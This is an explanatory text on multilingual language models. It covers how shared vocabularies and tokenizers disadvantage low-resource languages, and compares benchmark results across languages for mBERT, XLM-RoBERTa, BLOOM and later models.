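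Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, went further and gave groups of languages entire models. Their system, X-ELM, starts from copies of one multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each copy, called an expert, then continues training on its own group of languages. With 16 languages and 21 billion tokens of further training in total, eight experts reached an average perplexity of 11.77. A single model with the same budget reached 12.68. The experts were better in all 16 languages. (The paper's headline improvement of 1.20 compares these experts with a single model that had half the training. At equal budgets the difference is 0.91.)

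The best arrangement paired similar languages. In 15 of the 16 languages, an expert trained on two languages beat one trained on that language alone. The exception was Swahili, which was paired with Vietnamese, an unrelated language. Part of the overall gain over the single model may simply come from extra training, though. Each pair received an eighth of the training regardless of how much text it had, so languages with less text, such as Hindi, may have received more training than they did in the single model.

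The gains were much smaller on downstream tasks. On XNLI without worked examples, the paired experts scored 44.2% and the single model 44.3%. On a story-completion test, the experts scored 57.8%, ahead of the single model's 56.1% but level with the model that both started from.

X-ELM was more clearly useful for adding languages. Blevins and colleagues trained new experts for Hebrew and Azerbaijani, starting from the experts for Arabic and Turkish. Hebrew perplexity was 26.2, compared with 53.1 when they added the new languages to a single model. The single model also got worse at languages left out of the new training, while the existing experts did not change.

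A developer who needs only one language can continue training a multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed one trained from scratch until each had trained on 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the model trained from scratch did better. These counts exclude the trillion tokens used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable only if someone else has already trained it.

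X-MOD and X-ELM usually assign parameters to languages in advance, but a mixture-of-experts model learns the assignment during training. Each layer contains several blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which one processes each token. Adding experts increases storage but barely changes the computation per token. In the Paderborn team's models, the penalty for going from 12 languages to 200 fell as the number of experts grew, from 0.080 with one expert to 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32.

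That figure comes from text similar to the training data. On two separate collections of translated text, 32 experts reduced the penalty by only 20–62%, depending on model size. Extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but less on two tests of commonsense reasoning. They also need considerable memory, since the team's largest model used 1.15 billion parameters for each token but stored 21.2 billion.

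The team also tested whether every language recovers when the average does. They expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200 and trained it until the average loss on the original 50 returned to its earlier level, at 1.92 times the original computing. At that point 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before, but larger gains in the other 18 offset this in the average. Bringing all 50 back to their earlier levels took 2.32 times the original computing.

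## How does a shared vocabulary favour some languages?

The mix of languages affects a model before training starts, because developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text. Languages with more text in the sample have more of their words stored as single tokens. Words in other languages are split into more pieces, so text in those languages takes more time and computation to process. The extra splitting often lowers accuracy too, though how much varies a lot by task and language.

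### From sampled text to tokens

mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM use different methods to choose tokens, but all three methods depend on how often strings of characters occur in the sample. BLOOM's method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with the smallest units of text. It counts every adjacent pair of units, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. WordPiece, which Google used for mBERT, also builds tokens by merging but scores the pairs differently. Facebook used a unigram model for XLM-RoBERTa, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large list of candidates and repeatedly removes the ones that help least in predicting the text.

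The counts cover all the languages together. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of Swahili. ROOTS has about 2,050 times as much English as Swahili, so under the natural distribution that word is roughly as frequent in the combined text as an English word that occurs once in two million words of English. With mBERT's exponent of 0.7, the equivalent English word occurs once in 60,000 to 100,000 words, and with an exponent of 0.3 on CC-100, once in about 5,000. The exponent therefore largely determines whether a common Swahili word or a rare English word gets a place in the vocabulary.

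Strings that are frequent in large languages can also cause words in small ones to be split badly. In *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*, Chung, Garrette and colleagues (2020) built a standard joint vocabulary from 104 Wikipedias. It split "lazima", a common Swahili adverb, into "la" and "zima", probably because "la" is a useful token in French and Spanish.

Languages that share a script have an advantage, because a string that appears in several of them is counted across all their text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "hotel", which is spelled the same in English, Spanish, Polish and many other languages. The Korean word, 호텔, is counted only in Korean text.

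### Three ways to handle a rare character

| | mBERT (cased) | XLM-RoBERTa | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | WordPiece | unigram model, using SentencePiece software | byte-level BPE |
| Entries | 119,547 | 250,002 | 250,680 |
| Character missing from the vocabulary | becomes an unknown token | becomes an unknown token | splits into bytes |

mBERT needs language-specific tools to prepare text before it splits words into tokens. SentencePiece works directly on raw text, and Conneau and colleagues found that switching to it cost no accuracy.

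An unknown token loses information because the same token stands for every missing character. BLOOM avoids this by building its tokens from the bytes that encode each character. Its vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any text, but text in a script with few tokens of its own becomes a very long sequence.

Petrov and colleagues measured those lengths with 2,000 sentences that professionals had translated into 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English, a ratio they call the premium.

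| | XLM-RoBERTa | BLOOM | Deliberately included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.97 | 0.95 | both |
| Arabic | 1.18 | 1.14 | both |
| Italian | 1.19 | 1.62 | XLM-RoBERTa only |
| Bulgarian | 1.16 | 2.49 | XLM-RoBERTa only |
| Uyghur | 1.41 | 3.67 | XLM-RoBERTa only |
| Shan | 4.43 | 12.06 | neither |
| Santali | over 10% unknown | 12.71 | neither |

BLOOM's vocabulary is about as fair as XLM-RoBERTa's to Chinese and Arabic, but much less fair to languages that BigScience left out. Shan, a language of Myanmar, and Santali, a language of India, have the worst results in both models.

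Published examples show how tokenizers split words, though not for the same sentence in all three models. XLM-RoBERTa splits "narcolepsy" into "na", "r", "cole" and "psy". Petrov and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "Have a great day!" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. The Portuguese version, "Tenha um ótimo dia!", takes eight, because "Tenha" splits into two tokens and "ótimo" into three.

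The gap is wider for a low-resource language. *XLM-V* (Liang, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) reports that XLM-RoBERTa needs an average of 29.1 tokens for an English sentence and 43.9 for the same sentence in Xhosa.

### Fertility and its limits

Fertility is the average number of tokens into which a tokenizer splits a word. It is 1 if every word is a single token, and higher if the tokenizer breaks words up. BigScience aimed to keep BLOOM's fertility within 10 percentage points of a single-language tokenizer's in each language. It tried vocabularies of 150,000 and 250,000 tokens and chose the larger one to meet that goal. *BLOOM* reports the results for six languages:

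| | Single-language tokenizer | BLOOM | Published difference | Difference relative to the single-language tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.30 | 1.17 | −11% | −10% |
| English | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanish | 1.12 | 1.16 | +3% | +4% |
| Chinese | 1.50 | 1.58 | +5% | +5% |
| Hindi | 1.07 | 1.18 | +9% | +10% |
| Arabic | 1.16 | 1.34 | +13% | +16% |

The published percentages seem to use BLOOM's fertility as the denominator, which makes the increases look slightly smaller. Arabic misses the target with either denominator. BLOOM's advantage in French probably comes from having a much larger vocabulary than the French tokenizer.

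The bigger problem is that the table omits languages such as Yoruba and Chitumbuka, where fertility is likely to be worst. BigScience could compare only languages that already had a tokenizer of their own. Even Hindi, which has the least text of the six, has about 100 times as much as Swahili.

Fertility is useful for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but not for comparing languages. Chinese text has no spaces to mark where words end, and some languages pack a whole sentence into a word. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Splitting that word into six tokens would be no worse than using one token for each word of the English translation. Petrov and colleagues avoided this problem by counting tokens in translated sentences.

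Sharing a vocabulary is only one cause of unequal token counts. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content. This was partly because most tokenizers never merge across a space, so a language that uses many short words needs at least one token for each. Allowing such merges narrowed the gap, as did choosing a vocabulary size for each language separately.

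### What do extra tokens cost?

A model can process only a fixed number of tokens at once. XLM-RoBERTa's limit is 512, enough for about 18 average sentences in English but only 12 in Xhosa. BLOOM was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its tokenizer needs 12.06 times as many tokens for a text in Shan as for the same text in English, so a Shan sequence of that length has about as much content as 170 tokens of English.

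Extra tokens also cost money when a company charges by the token. Petrov and colleagues found that the tokenizer used for GPT-4 in 2023 produced 1.5 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, 11.7 times as many for Burmese and 15 times as many for Shan. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) examined OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results. Those speakers also tended to live in regions where the service was already less affordable.

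Processing time differs less between languages than token counts do. The English-only RoBERTa took almost twice as long to process a sentence in Shan as in English, even though Shan needed about 19 times as many tokens.

Petrov and colleagues estimated that English text would need only 10% more tokens if GPT-4's tokenizer kept a third of its vocabulary for English and used the rest for other languages. The last tokens added for a large language such as English are rare words, while the first ones added for a small language are common words.

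### How much of mBERT's weakness comes from its tokenizer?

Single-language BERT models often beat mBERT in their own language, but they usually have more training text as well as their own tokenizer. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) separated these two advantages. They first compared mBERT with existing single-language models in nine languages. mBERT's fertility was close to that of the single-language tokenizers in English, Indonesian and Chinese, but much higher in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish. The single-language models for Arabic, Finnish, Korean and Turkish had the largest leads over mBERT, but they had also trained on more text in their language than mBERT had, from twice as much to more than 40 times as much.

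Rust and colleagues then used only Wikipedia text to train two new models each for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, one with mBERT's tokenizer and one with a single-language tokenizer. The single-language tokenizer gave better results in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task.

| | mBERT | New model, mBERT's tokenizer | New model, own tokenizer | Existing single-language model |
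|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean question answering | 69.7 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Arabic question answering | 66.1 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Turkish question answering | 57.9 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| Finnish grammatical parsing | 88.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 94.4 |

(The question-answering scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. The parsing score is the percentage of words linked correctly to the rest of the sentence.)

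The difference between the second and third columns is the effect of the tokenizer, and the difference between the third and fourth is mostly the effect of more text. In Korean question answering, the tokenizer added 3.9 points and the extra text added 1.4. In Finnish parsing, the tokenizer made no difference and the extra text added 2.9 points. The share of the gap that the tokenizer explains therefore differs from case to case.

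Rust and colleagues concluded that the tokenizer matters as much as the amount of training text. Across all tasks, improvements over mBERT correlated with both lower fertility (0.36) and more training text (0.38). They acknowledged that they might have too few data points for reliable statistics, so these correlations can't establish that the two matter equally, but the controlled comparisons leave little doubt that the tokenizer matters.

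They also gave mBERT itself a new tokenizer for each language, training new token vectors while leaving the other parameters unchanged. This helped in 19 of 24 cases. Part of the gain may have come from the extra training, though, since the new vectors were trained for 250,000 steps on text in the target language and the original mBERT was not trained further.

It's still unclear whether accuracy improves because there are fewer tokens. Arnett and colleagues cite several studies that found a link and a careful 2024 experiment in English that found none. A single-language tokenizer also tends to split words in more meaningful places, which could help even if the number of tokens stayed the same.

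### Larger vocabularies

If XLM-RoBERTa's 100 languages shared no tokens, its vocabulary would have room for only 2,500 per language, compared with about 30,000 in a typical single-language BERT model. A larger vocabulary would give each language more tokens, but the extra token vectors take up parameters that the layers could use.

Conneau and colleagues tested this trade-off with 100-language models trained on Wikipedia. They raised the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the layers to keep the total parameter count constant. Average XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the gain from the larger vocabulary outweighed the loss from the narrower layers. In another test, they increased the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 tokens without changing the layers, which improved accuracy by more than 3 points but added roughly 295 million parameters. They chose 250,000 tokens for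 XLM-RoBERTa partly to limit computation, since the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary each time it makes a prediction.

Chung, Garrette and colleagues improved the vocabulary without making it larger. They built a small vocabulary for each of 104 languages and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how much these vocabularies overlapped. They then built a separate vocabulary for each cluster and combined the eight. Japanese, Chinese and Korean formed one cluster, so Latin letters no longer took up space that their characters needed.

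With both vocabularies at 488,000 tokens, the clustered one raised average XNLI accuracy from 68.0% to 70.1% and cut the rate of unknown tokens from 0.2% to 0.025%. On a name-recognition test, scores rose from 54.8 to 62.8 in Yoruba and from 32.9 to 61.8 in Urdu, but fell by about two points in Spanish. Average sentence length fell by only 3%, so the improvement probably came more from better splits and fewer unknown tokens than from shorter text.

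Giving every language its own vocabulary did not improve results on the minimal-answer task of TyDi QA. The score was 55.5, compared with 55.6 for one joint vocabulary and 58.5 for eight vocabularies, each shared by a cluster of languages. Related languages seem to benefit from sharing some tokens, even though transfer between languages can occur without them.

Liang and colleagues built XLM-V, a version of XLM-RoBERTa Base that combines clustering with a much larger vocabulary of a million tokens. They also changed how they divided the vocabulary among the clusters. Their method gave Chinese and Japanese 102,722 tokens, where the earlier method would have given them 28,593.

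XLM-V averaged 3.5 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa across seven tests, but two of the tests account for more than two-thirds of that gain. One was picking out names in African languages, where the score rose from 20.9 to 32.1. The other was a version of XNLI in Indigenous languages of the Americas, where the score rose from 39.6 to 45.4. On XNLI, the average rose by only 1.1 points, although Swahili gained 4.7.

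XLM-V has about three times as many parameters as XLM-RoBERTa Base, which may explain some of its improvement but not all of it. In shorter training runs, XLM-V's vocabulary beat a million-token vocabulary built by XLM-RoBERTa's method by 1.3 points on XNLI. Increasing the vocabulary from 1 million to 1.5 million tokens made results worse, probably because the added tokens were too rare for the model to learn their vectors well. The larger vocabulary also made each pretraining step take 2.5 times as long.

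### Making token counts more equal

*Equity with Efficiency* tested newer methods on English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same text. The tokenizers learned from a million sentences, divided among the languages in nearly natural proportions, with 604,793 in English and only 236 in Lao.

Parity-aware BPE picks the merge that most helps the language with the worst compression, whereas ordinary BPE picks the most frequent pair overall. Another method, MYTE, gives short codes to morphemes, the meaningful parts of words.

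| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium over English | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Tokens in the training text | 72 billion | 82 billion | 269 billion |
| XNLI | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Choosing a cause or effect (XCOPA) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Translation from English (BLEU, out of 100) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 |

Parity-aware BPE removed most of the inequality between languages, but it used 14% more tokens overall and did not make the models more accurate. MYTE did best on XNLI and translation, but training took more than four times as long as with ordinary BPE, and its score on a story-completion test was close to chance. A fourth system, which groups bytes as it reads instead of using a fixed vocabulary, had a higher average premium than ordinary BPE.

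About 90% of the models' training text was English, so even with a perfectly fair tokenizer they would have had little text from which to learn Lao or Khmer. The baseline was also weak, because sampling the tokenizer's text with a lower exponent, as Google did for mBERT, might have closed part of the gap without changing the merging rule. Parity-aware BPE also requires the same sentences in every language, and these are often unavailable for the smallest languages.

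## How uneven is performance across the languages a model covers?

On XNLI, where guessing scores 33.3%, mBERT scored 82.1% in English and 50.4% in Swahili. XLM-RoBERTa cut the gap between the two languages from 32 points to 15. BLOOM translated Swahili into good English, but its translations to and from Yoruba were meaningless. The strongest models of late 2026 answer multiple-choice questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but nearly every model in one translation test that year failed on African and South American languages.

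### mBERT in 99 languages

Early tests of mBERT covered at most 39 languages, most of them with large Wikipedias. In 2020, Wu and Dredze tested it on picking out names in 99 of its 104 languages, and on two grammar tasks in 54. They fine-tuned mBERT separately on labelled examples in each language, so each score reflects how well the model handles that language without transfer from English.

They compared mBERT's scores with the published scores of earlier systems. The earlier system for recognizing names used no large pretrained model. The table groups the languages by the size of their compressed Wikipedia archives and gives average F1 scores.

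| Wikipedia archive | Languages | Earlier system | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–22 MB (such as Yoruba) | 10 | 92.2 | 81.7 |
| 22–44 MB (such as Swahili) | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44–88 MB | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 88–354 MB | 30 | 85.6 | 91.1 |
| 354 MB–1.4 GB | 17 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| 1.4–5.7 GB | 10 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| English | 1 | 91.8 | 84.6 |

mBERT won in 25 of the 30 languages in the fourth row, but in only 7 of the 29 languages with the smallest Wikipedias. Google had given those small languages extra weight in training, and it wasn't enough. The results also vary a lot between languages of similar size. mBERT was 9 points ahead in Luxembourgish, which is close to German, and 27 points behind in Western Punjabi.

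mBERT also lost ground in the largest languages, though most of the deficit in the 1.4–5.7 GB row comes from Cebuano, whose Wikipedia is mostly the work of a program. mBERT scored 72.4 there and the earlier system 96.3. Without Cebuano the two averages are less than a point apart.

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the test sets, which were built automatically from each language's Wikipedia, differ in difficulty. The earlier system did best in the ten smallest languages, which suggests that their test sets were easy.

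The grammar tasks give little evidence about small languages, because Irish is the only one of the 29 smallest that they include. In Irish, mBERT was slightly better than the competing system at tagging parts of speech (92.4% against 90.6%) and at working out which words depend on which (81.2% against 78.4%). It was slightly worse when it also had to name the relation, such as subject or object (67.8% against 69.1%). Larger languages mostly followed the same pattern. The competing system had learned tagging and parsing together, which probably helped it name relations.

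### Is Wikipedia size the cause?

A language with a small Wikipedia also tends to have few labelled examples for fine-tuning, since the examples came from Wikipedia too. Some languages had only 100 labelled sentences. To separate the two, Wu and Dredze fitted a linear model of the name-recognition score:

$$\text{F1} = a + b\,\log_2(\text{labelled data}) + c\,\log_2(\text{Wikipedia size})$$

Because of the logarithms, *b* and *c* give the change in score associated with a doubling. When Wikipedia size is the only factor, each doubling is associated with a score 1.5 points higher. When the model includes both factors, a doubling of labelled data is associated with a score 2.9 points higher, and a doubling of Wikipedia size with a score 1.4 points lower (confidence interval 0.6 to 2.2 points lower).

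The change of sign shows that the simple correlation between Wikipedia size and performance came largely from the labelled data. The negative coefficient may only reflect the uneven test sets, so we can't conclude from it that more pretraining text makes mBERT worse. If small Wikipedias contain simple, repetitive articles, names in them are easier to find, and a language with a small Wikipedia will score well relative to its amount of labelled data. Wu and Dredze accept that a regression like this can't explain why mBERT does poorly in small languages, so they also ran an experiment.

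### Would small languages do better alone?

Wu and Dredze tested whether small languages do worse in mBERT because they share it with a hundred others. They trained a separate model on each of the Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba Wikipedias, using the standard BERT design and three variations, with fewer layers, a smaller vocabulary or shorter passages of text. They also trained two models on pairs of related languages, Latvian with Lithuanian and Afrikaans with Dutch.

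| Name recognition, F1 | Latvian | Afrikaans | Mongolian | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tokens | 21.8 million | 28.8 million | 6.4 million | 0.9 million |
| mBERT | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Single language, standard design | 93.0 | 90.9 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Single language, best of four designs | 93.4 | 91.8 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
| Paired with a relative, standard design | 93.2 | 91.9 | – | – |

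The single-language models did worse than mBERT in every comparison except part-of-speech tagging in Latvian. The best design for Yoruba, the one with the smaller vocabulary, nearly matched mBERT, but the same design scored only 41.7 in Mongolian, so the Yoruba result may be partly luck.

Each of these models trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped and might have closed the gap with more training. The Mongolian and Yoruba models had already begun to overfit, so more training on the same text would not have helped.

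Pairing a language with a related one helped a little, and more when the related language had a lot of text. Dutch has over ten times as much text as Afrikaans, and adding it raised the Afrikaans score for naming grammatical relations from 80.1% to 81.7%. Lithuanian has about as little text as Latvian, and adding it raised the Latvian score by only 0.2 points. mBERT still scored higher on that task, by 1.5 points in Afrikaans and 3.4 in Latvian.

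So sharing a model helped these languages overall. Their problem was that they had too little text, or that the training method needed too much. This agrees with the later finding that text in other languages helps a language with little text of its own and hurts one with a lot.

### XNLI scores by language

XLM-RoBERTa had far more text to learn from, and its gains over mBERT are largest where mBERT was weakest. These are the XNLI accuracies that Conneau and colleagues reported after fine-tuning in English:

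| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa Base | XLM-RoBERTa (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.1 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Spanish | 74.3 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| French | 73.8 | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| German | 71.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| Vietnamese | 69.5 | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Chinese | 69.3 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Russian | 69.0 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| Bulgarian | 68.9 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Greek | 66.4 | 77.5 | 82.9 |
| Arabic | 64.9 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
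| Turkish | 61.6 | 74.2 | 79.6 |
| Hindi | 60.0 | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| Urdu | 58.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
| Thai | 55.8 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| Swahili | 50.4 | 66.5 | 73.9 |

The amount of text only partly explains the ranking of languages. Thai, Greek and Bulgarian have Wikipedias of about the same size, but mBERT scored 11 to 13 points lower in Thai than in the other two. Thai has its own script, no spaces between words, and no close relative among the languages with the most text, so it probably benefited less from the training text in other languages.

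Part of the gap to English comes from fine-tuning only on English examples. When Conneau and colleagues added machine translations of those examples in the other 14 languages, XLM-RoBERTa's Swahili score rose from 73.9% to 78.0% and its English score stayed at 89.1%. This closed about a quarter of the gap between the two languages without any change to the pretraining.

For Swahili, translating questions into English worked better than using mBERT directly. An English-only BERT scored 65.8% on Swahili questions machine-translated into English, 15 points more than mBERT scored on the originals. XLM-RoBERTa, however, scored 7 points higher on the original Swahili than the translation method did, even when the English model was the stronger RoBERTa.

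XNLI probably makes coverage look more even than it is. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) machine-translated XNLI and three other tests into 198 languages. They then tested three models, including XLM-RoBERTa and a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions. They counted a language as low-resource if it supplied less than 0.1% of a model's training data. By that definition, Swahili is the only XNLI language that is low-resource for XLM-RoBERTa, but most languages outside XNLI supply less data.

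Testing only the languages in the usual benchmarks overstated performance in low-resource languages by up to 4 points compared with testing the full set. The true gap may be smaller, because the translation system used in the test was also worse in small languages, and its mistakes lowered the tested model's scores.

### More text or a bigger model?

Conneau and colleagues showed the effect of the training text by training two BERT-sized models on the same seven languages, one on Wikipedia text and the other on web text. Comparing the two sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, both trained on CC-100, shows the effect of a bigger network.

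| | Wikipedia | Web text | Gain from web text | Gain from a bigger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.3 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| French | 76.8 | 78.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| German | 74.7 | 79.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Russian | 72.5 | 76.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 73.1 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Urdu | 62.3 | 66.9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Swahili | 60.8 | 71.2 | 10.4 | 7.4 |

Adding web text and using a bigger network each helped every language, and Swahili gained the most from both. The web text narrowed the gap between English and Swahili by 7 points, and the bigger network narrowed it by 4. In Urdu, which had a larger Wikipedia than Swahili, the bigger network helped slightly more than the extra text.

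These figures allow a rough breakdown of XLM-RoBERTa's 23.5-point lead over mBERT in Swahili. The Base model, whose layers are the same size as mBERT's, led by 16.1 points, so the bigger network accounts for the other 7.4. If web text added about 10 points, as it did in the seven-language models, about 6 of the Base model's 16.1 came from other changes, including the vocabulary and the length of training. Better training can produce a gain of about that size. Conneau and colleagues raised an older model's average from 71.3% to over 75%, mainly by training it for longer.

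The split is approximate, because the seven-language Wikipedia model started 10 points above mBERT in Swahili. A model with a hundred languages and a lower starting score might have gained more from the same text.

### When does a model learn each language?

A language with a low final score may have been weak throughout training or may have got worse partway through. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer retrained XLM-RoBERTa Base and saved 39 versions during training. They tested each version with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's vectors as input and leave the model unchanged.

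The model learned individual languages early. In every language tested, it came within 2% of its best score at predicting which words depend on each other in the first 20,000 of its 1.5 million training steps. On XNLI, this took about 100,000 steps for most languages. Transfer between languages came later, on average after 115,000 steps for word dependencies and 274,000 for XNLI, though this varied widely between language pairs.

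For many languages, the final model did worse than an earlier version. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this is another form of the curse of multilinguality. Larger languages were affected as well as small ones, and when the model lost accuracy on one task in a language, it often kept its accuracy on another. Its predictions of hidden words kept improving in every language throughout training.

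"Forgetting" may be too strong a word for some of this. The probes read only the top layer, and much of what disappeared from that layer turned up in lower ones. In the languages checked, the best layer beat the top one by an average of 7.6 points at naming grammatical relations and 2.9 points on XNLI. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers and may recover what the probes missed.

The factors that predict successful transfer vary by task. On XNLI, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the amount of pretraining text in the target language and −0.32 with that language's grammatical distance from the source language. For part-of-speech tagging, the correlation was only 0.04 with the amount of text but −0.60 with grammatical distance. More Swahili text should therefore improve a model's understanding of Swahili sentences more than its transfer of grammar from English.

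In an appendix, Blevins and colleagues state that they set the sampling exponent to 0.7 and that XLM-RoBERTa actually used the same value, although the original paper reported 0.3. They are probably right, since Zettlemoyer co-wrote both papers.

If so, XLM-RoBERTa used the same exponent as mBERT, and English made up about 39 times as much of its training as Swahili, not 4.8 times. The estimated number of passes over the Swahili text falls from about a hundred to about 40, and over the Xhosa text from about a thousand to under a hundred. XLM-RoBERTa's strong Swahili results would be due less to heavy reweighting and more to the web text.

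### BLOOM's translations

BLOOM can write text as well as classify it, so it can be tested on translation. In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) gave it one example translation followed by a sentence to translate. They scored the output with a version of BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. They compared the results with published scores for M2M-100, a much smaller model built only for translation.

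| | Into English: BLOOM | Into English: M2M-100 | From English: BLOOM | From English: M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 45.6 | 37.2 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Arabic | 40.3 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 17.9 |
| Hindi | 35.1 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Bengali | 29.9 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Swahili | 37.4 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Scores for translation into English can be compared across source languages because the English reference sentences are the same. BLOOM scored higher translating from Swahili than from Hindi, although its training corpus, ROOTS, has about 100 times as much Hindi as Swahili. BLOOM was weaker at writing Swahili than at reading it. It beat M2M-100 by 7 points from Swahili into English but trailed it by 6 points from English into Swahili.

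Yoruba has more than a third as much text in ROOTS as Swahili, yet BLOOM could hardly translate it. Between Swahili and Yoruba, BLOOM scored 1.3 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. Bawden and Yvon attribute this to the two languages having fewer than 50,000 training tokens each. That figure must be a mistake, because even the 90 MB of Yoruba in ROOTS amounts to millions of tokens. A shortage of text also can't explain why Swahili did so much better. M2M-100 did just as badly on Yoruba, so the language or the test sentences may be part of the cause.

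BLOOM sometimes answered in the wrong language. When it was asked to translate 2,507 English sentences into Hindi without an example, a language classifier did not recognise 509 of the outputs (20%) as Hindi, and nearly all of those were in English. Giving it one example reduced the number to 76. For 3,003 sentences translated from English into French, one example reduced the number from 189 to 44. When the Hindi prompt was instead phrased as a question ("What is the Hindi translation of…"), only 10 outputs were in Hindi.

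BLOOM also often added Spanish, German and Italian translations after a correct English one, which lowered its BLEU score. Without a worked example in the prompt, its raw score from Hindi into English was 3.4, but it rose to 30.2 when Bawden and Yvon kept only the first translation. A model can therefore score low on a prompted test because it misunderstood the request, even if it knows the language.

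### How large is the gap now?

Models from 2024 and 2025 still did much worse in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles regional averages on two tests. In SIB-200, a model identifies the topic of a sentence, and in Belebele, it answers multiple-choice questions about a short passage.

| | SIB-200, Africa | SIB-200, Europe | Belebele, Africa | Belebele, Europe |
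|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 69.6% | 87.5% | 70.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 88.2% | 77.0% | 87.2% |

(Europe here excludes eastern Europe, where the scores are almost the same.)

Africa had the lowest average of the eight regions for every model on both tests. GPT-4o had the smallest gap on Belebele, partly because it did worse than the other two models in Europe.

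Azime and colleagues also give results for 14 African languages on seven tasks. GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 in those languages and 81.0 in English. The gap was only 3 points for recognising what a user wants, but 21 for judging whether one sentence implies another, 23 for mathematics and 26 for translation. Google's 27-billion-parameter models improved from one generation to the next, with the African average rising from 43.5 for Gemma 2 to 52.6 for Gemma 3, while their English scores stayed about the same.

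Some low scores have causes other than a shortage of training text. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a test that the models solved almost perfectly in English. In French, which has plenty of text, GPT-5's score fell by 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15.2%, sometimes more than in Swahili or Telugu. The models tended to score poorly in the same languages, which suggests that the translated questions were faulty.

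*IndicParam* (2025) tested models on South Asian languages. GPT-5 averaged 45.1% in the group with the least text, which includes Bodo and Santali, and 44.9% in a better-resourced group that includes Gujarati and Marathi. The low scores in both groups suggest that the questions themselves are hard.

The newest models have nearly closed the gap on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions on many subjects, as a percentage of each model's English score:

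| | French | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In an earlier version of Anthropic's table, which included Claude Opus 4.1, Yoruba results ranged from 52.7% to 80.3%. That version used a different translation of the questions, so the results are not exactly comparable, but the change in translation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The languages rank in the same order in both versions, and the gap is still widest in the cheapest model.

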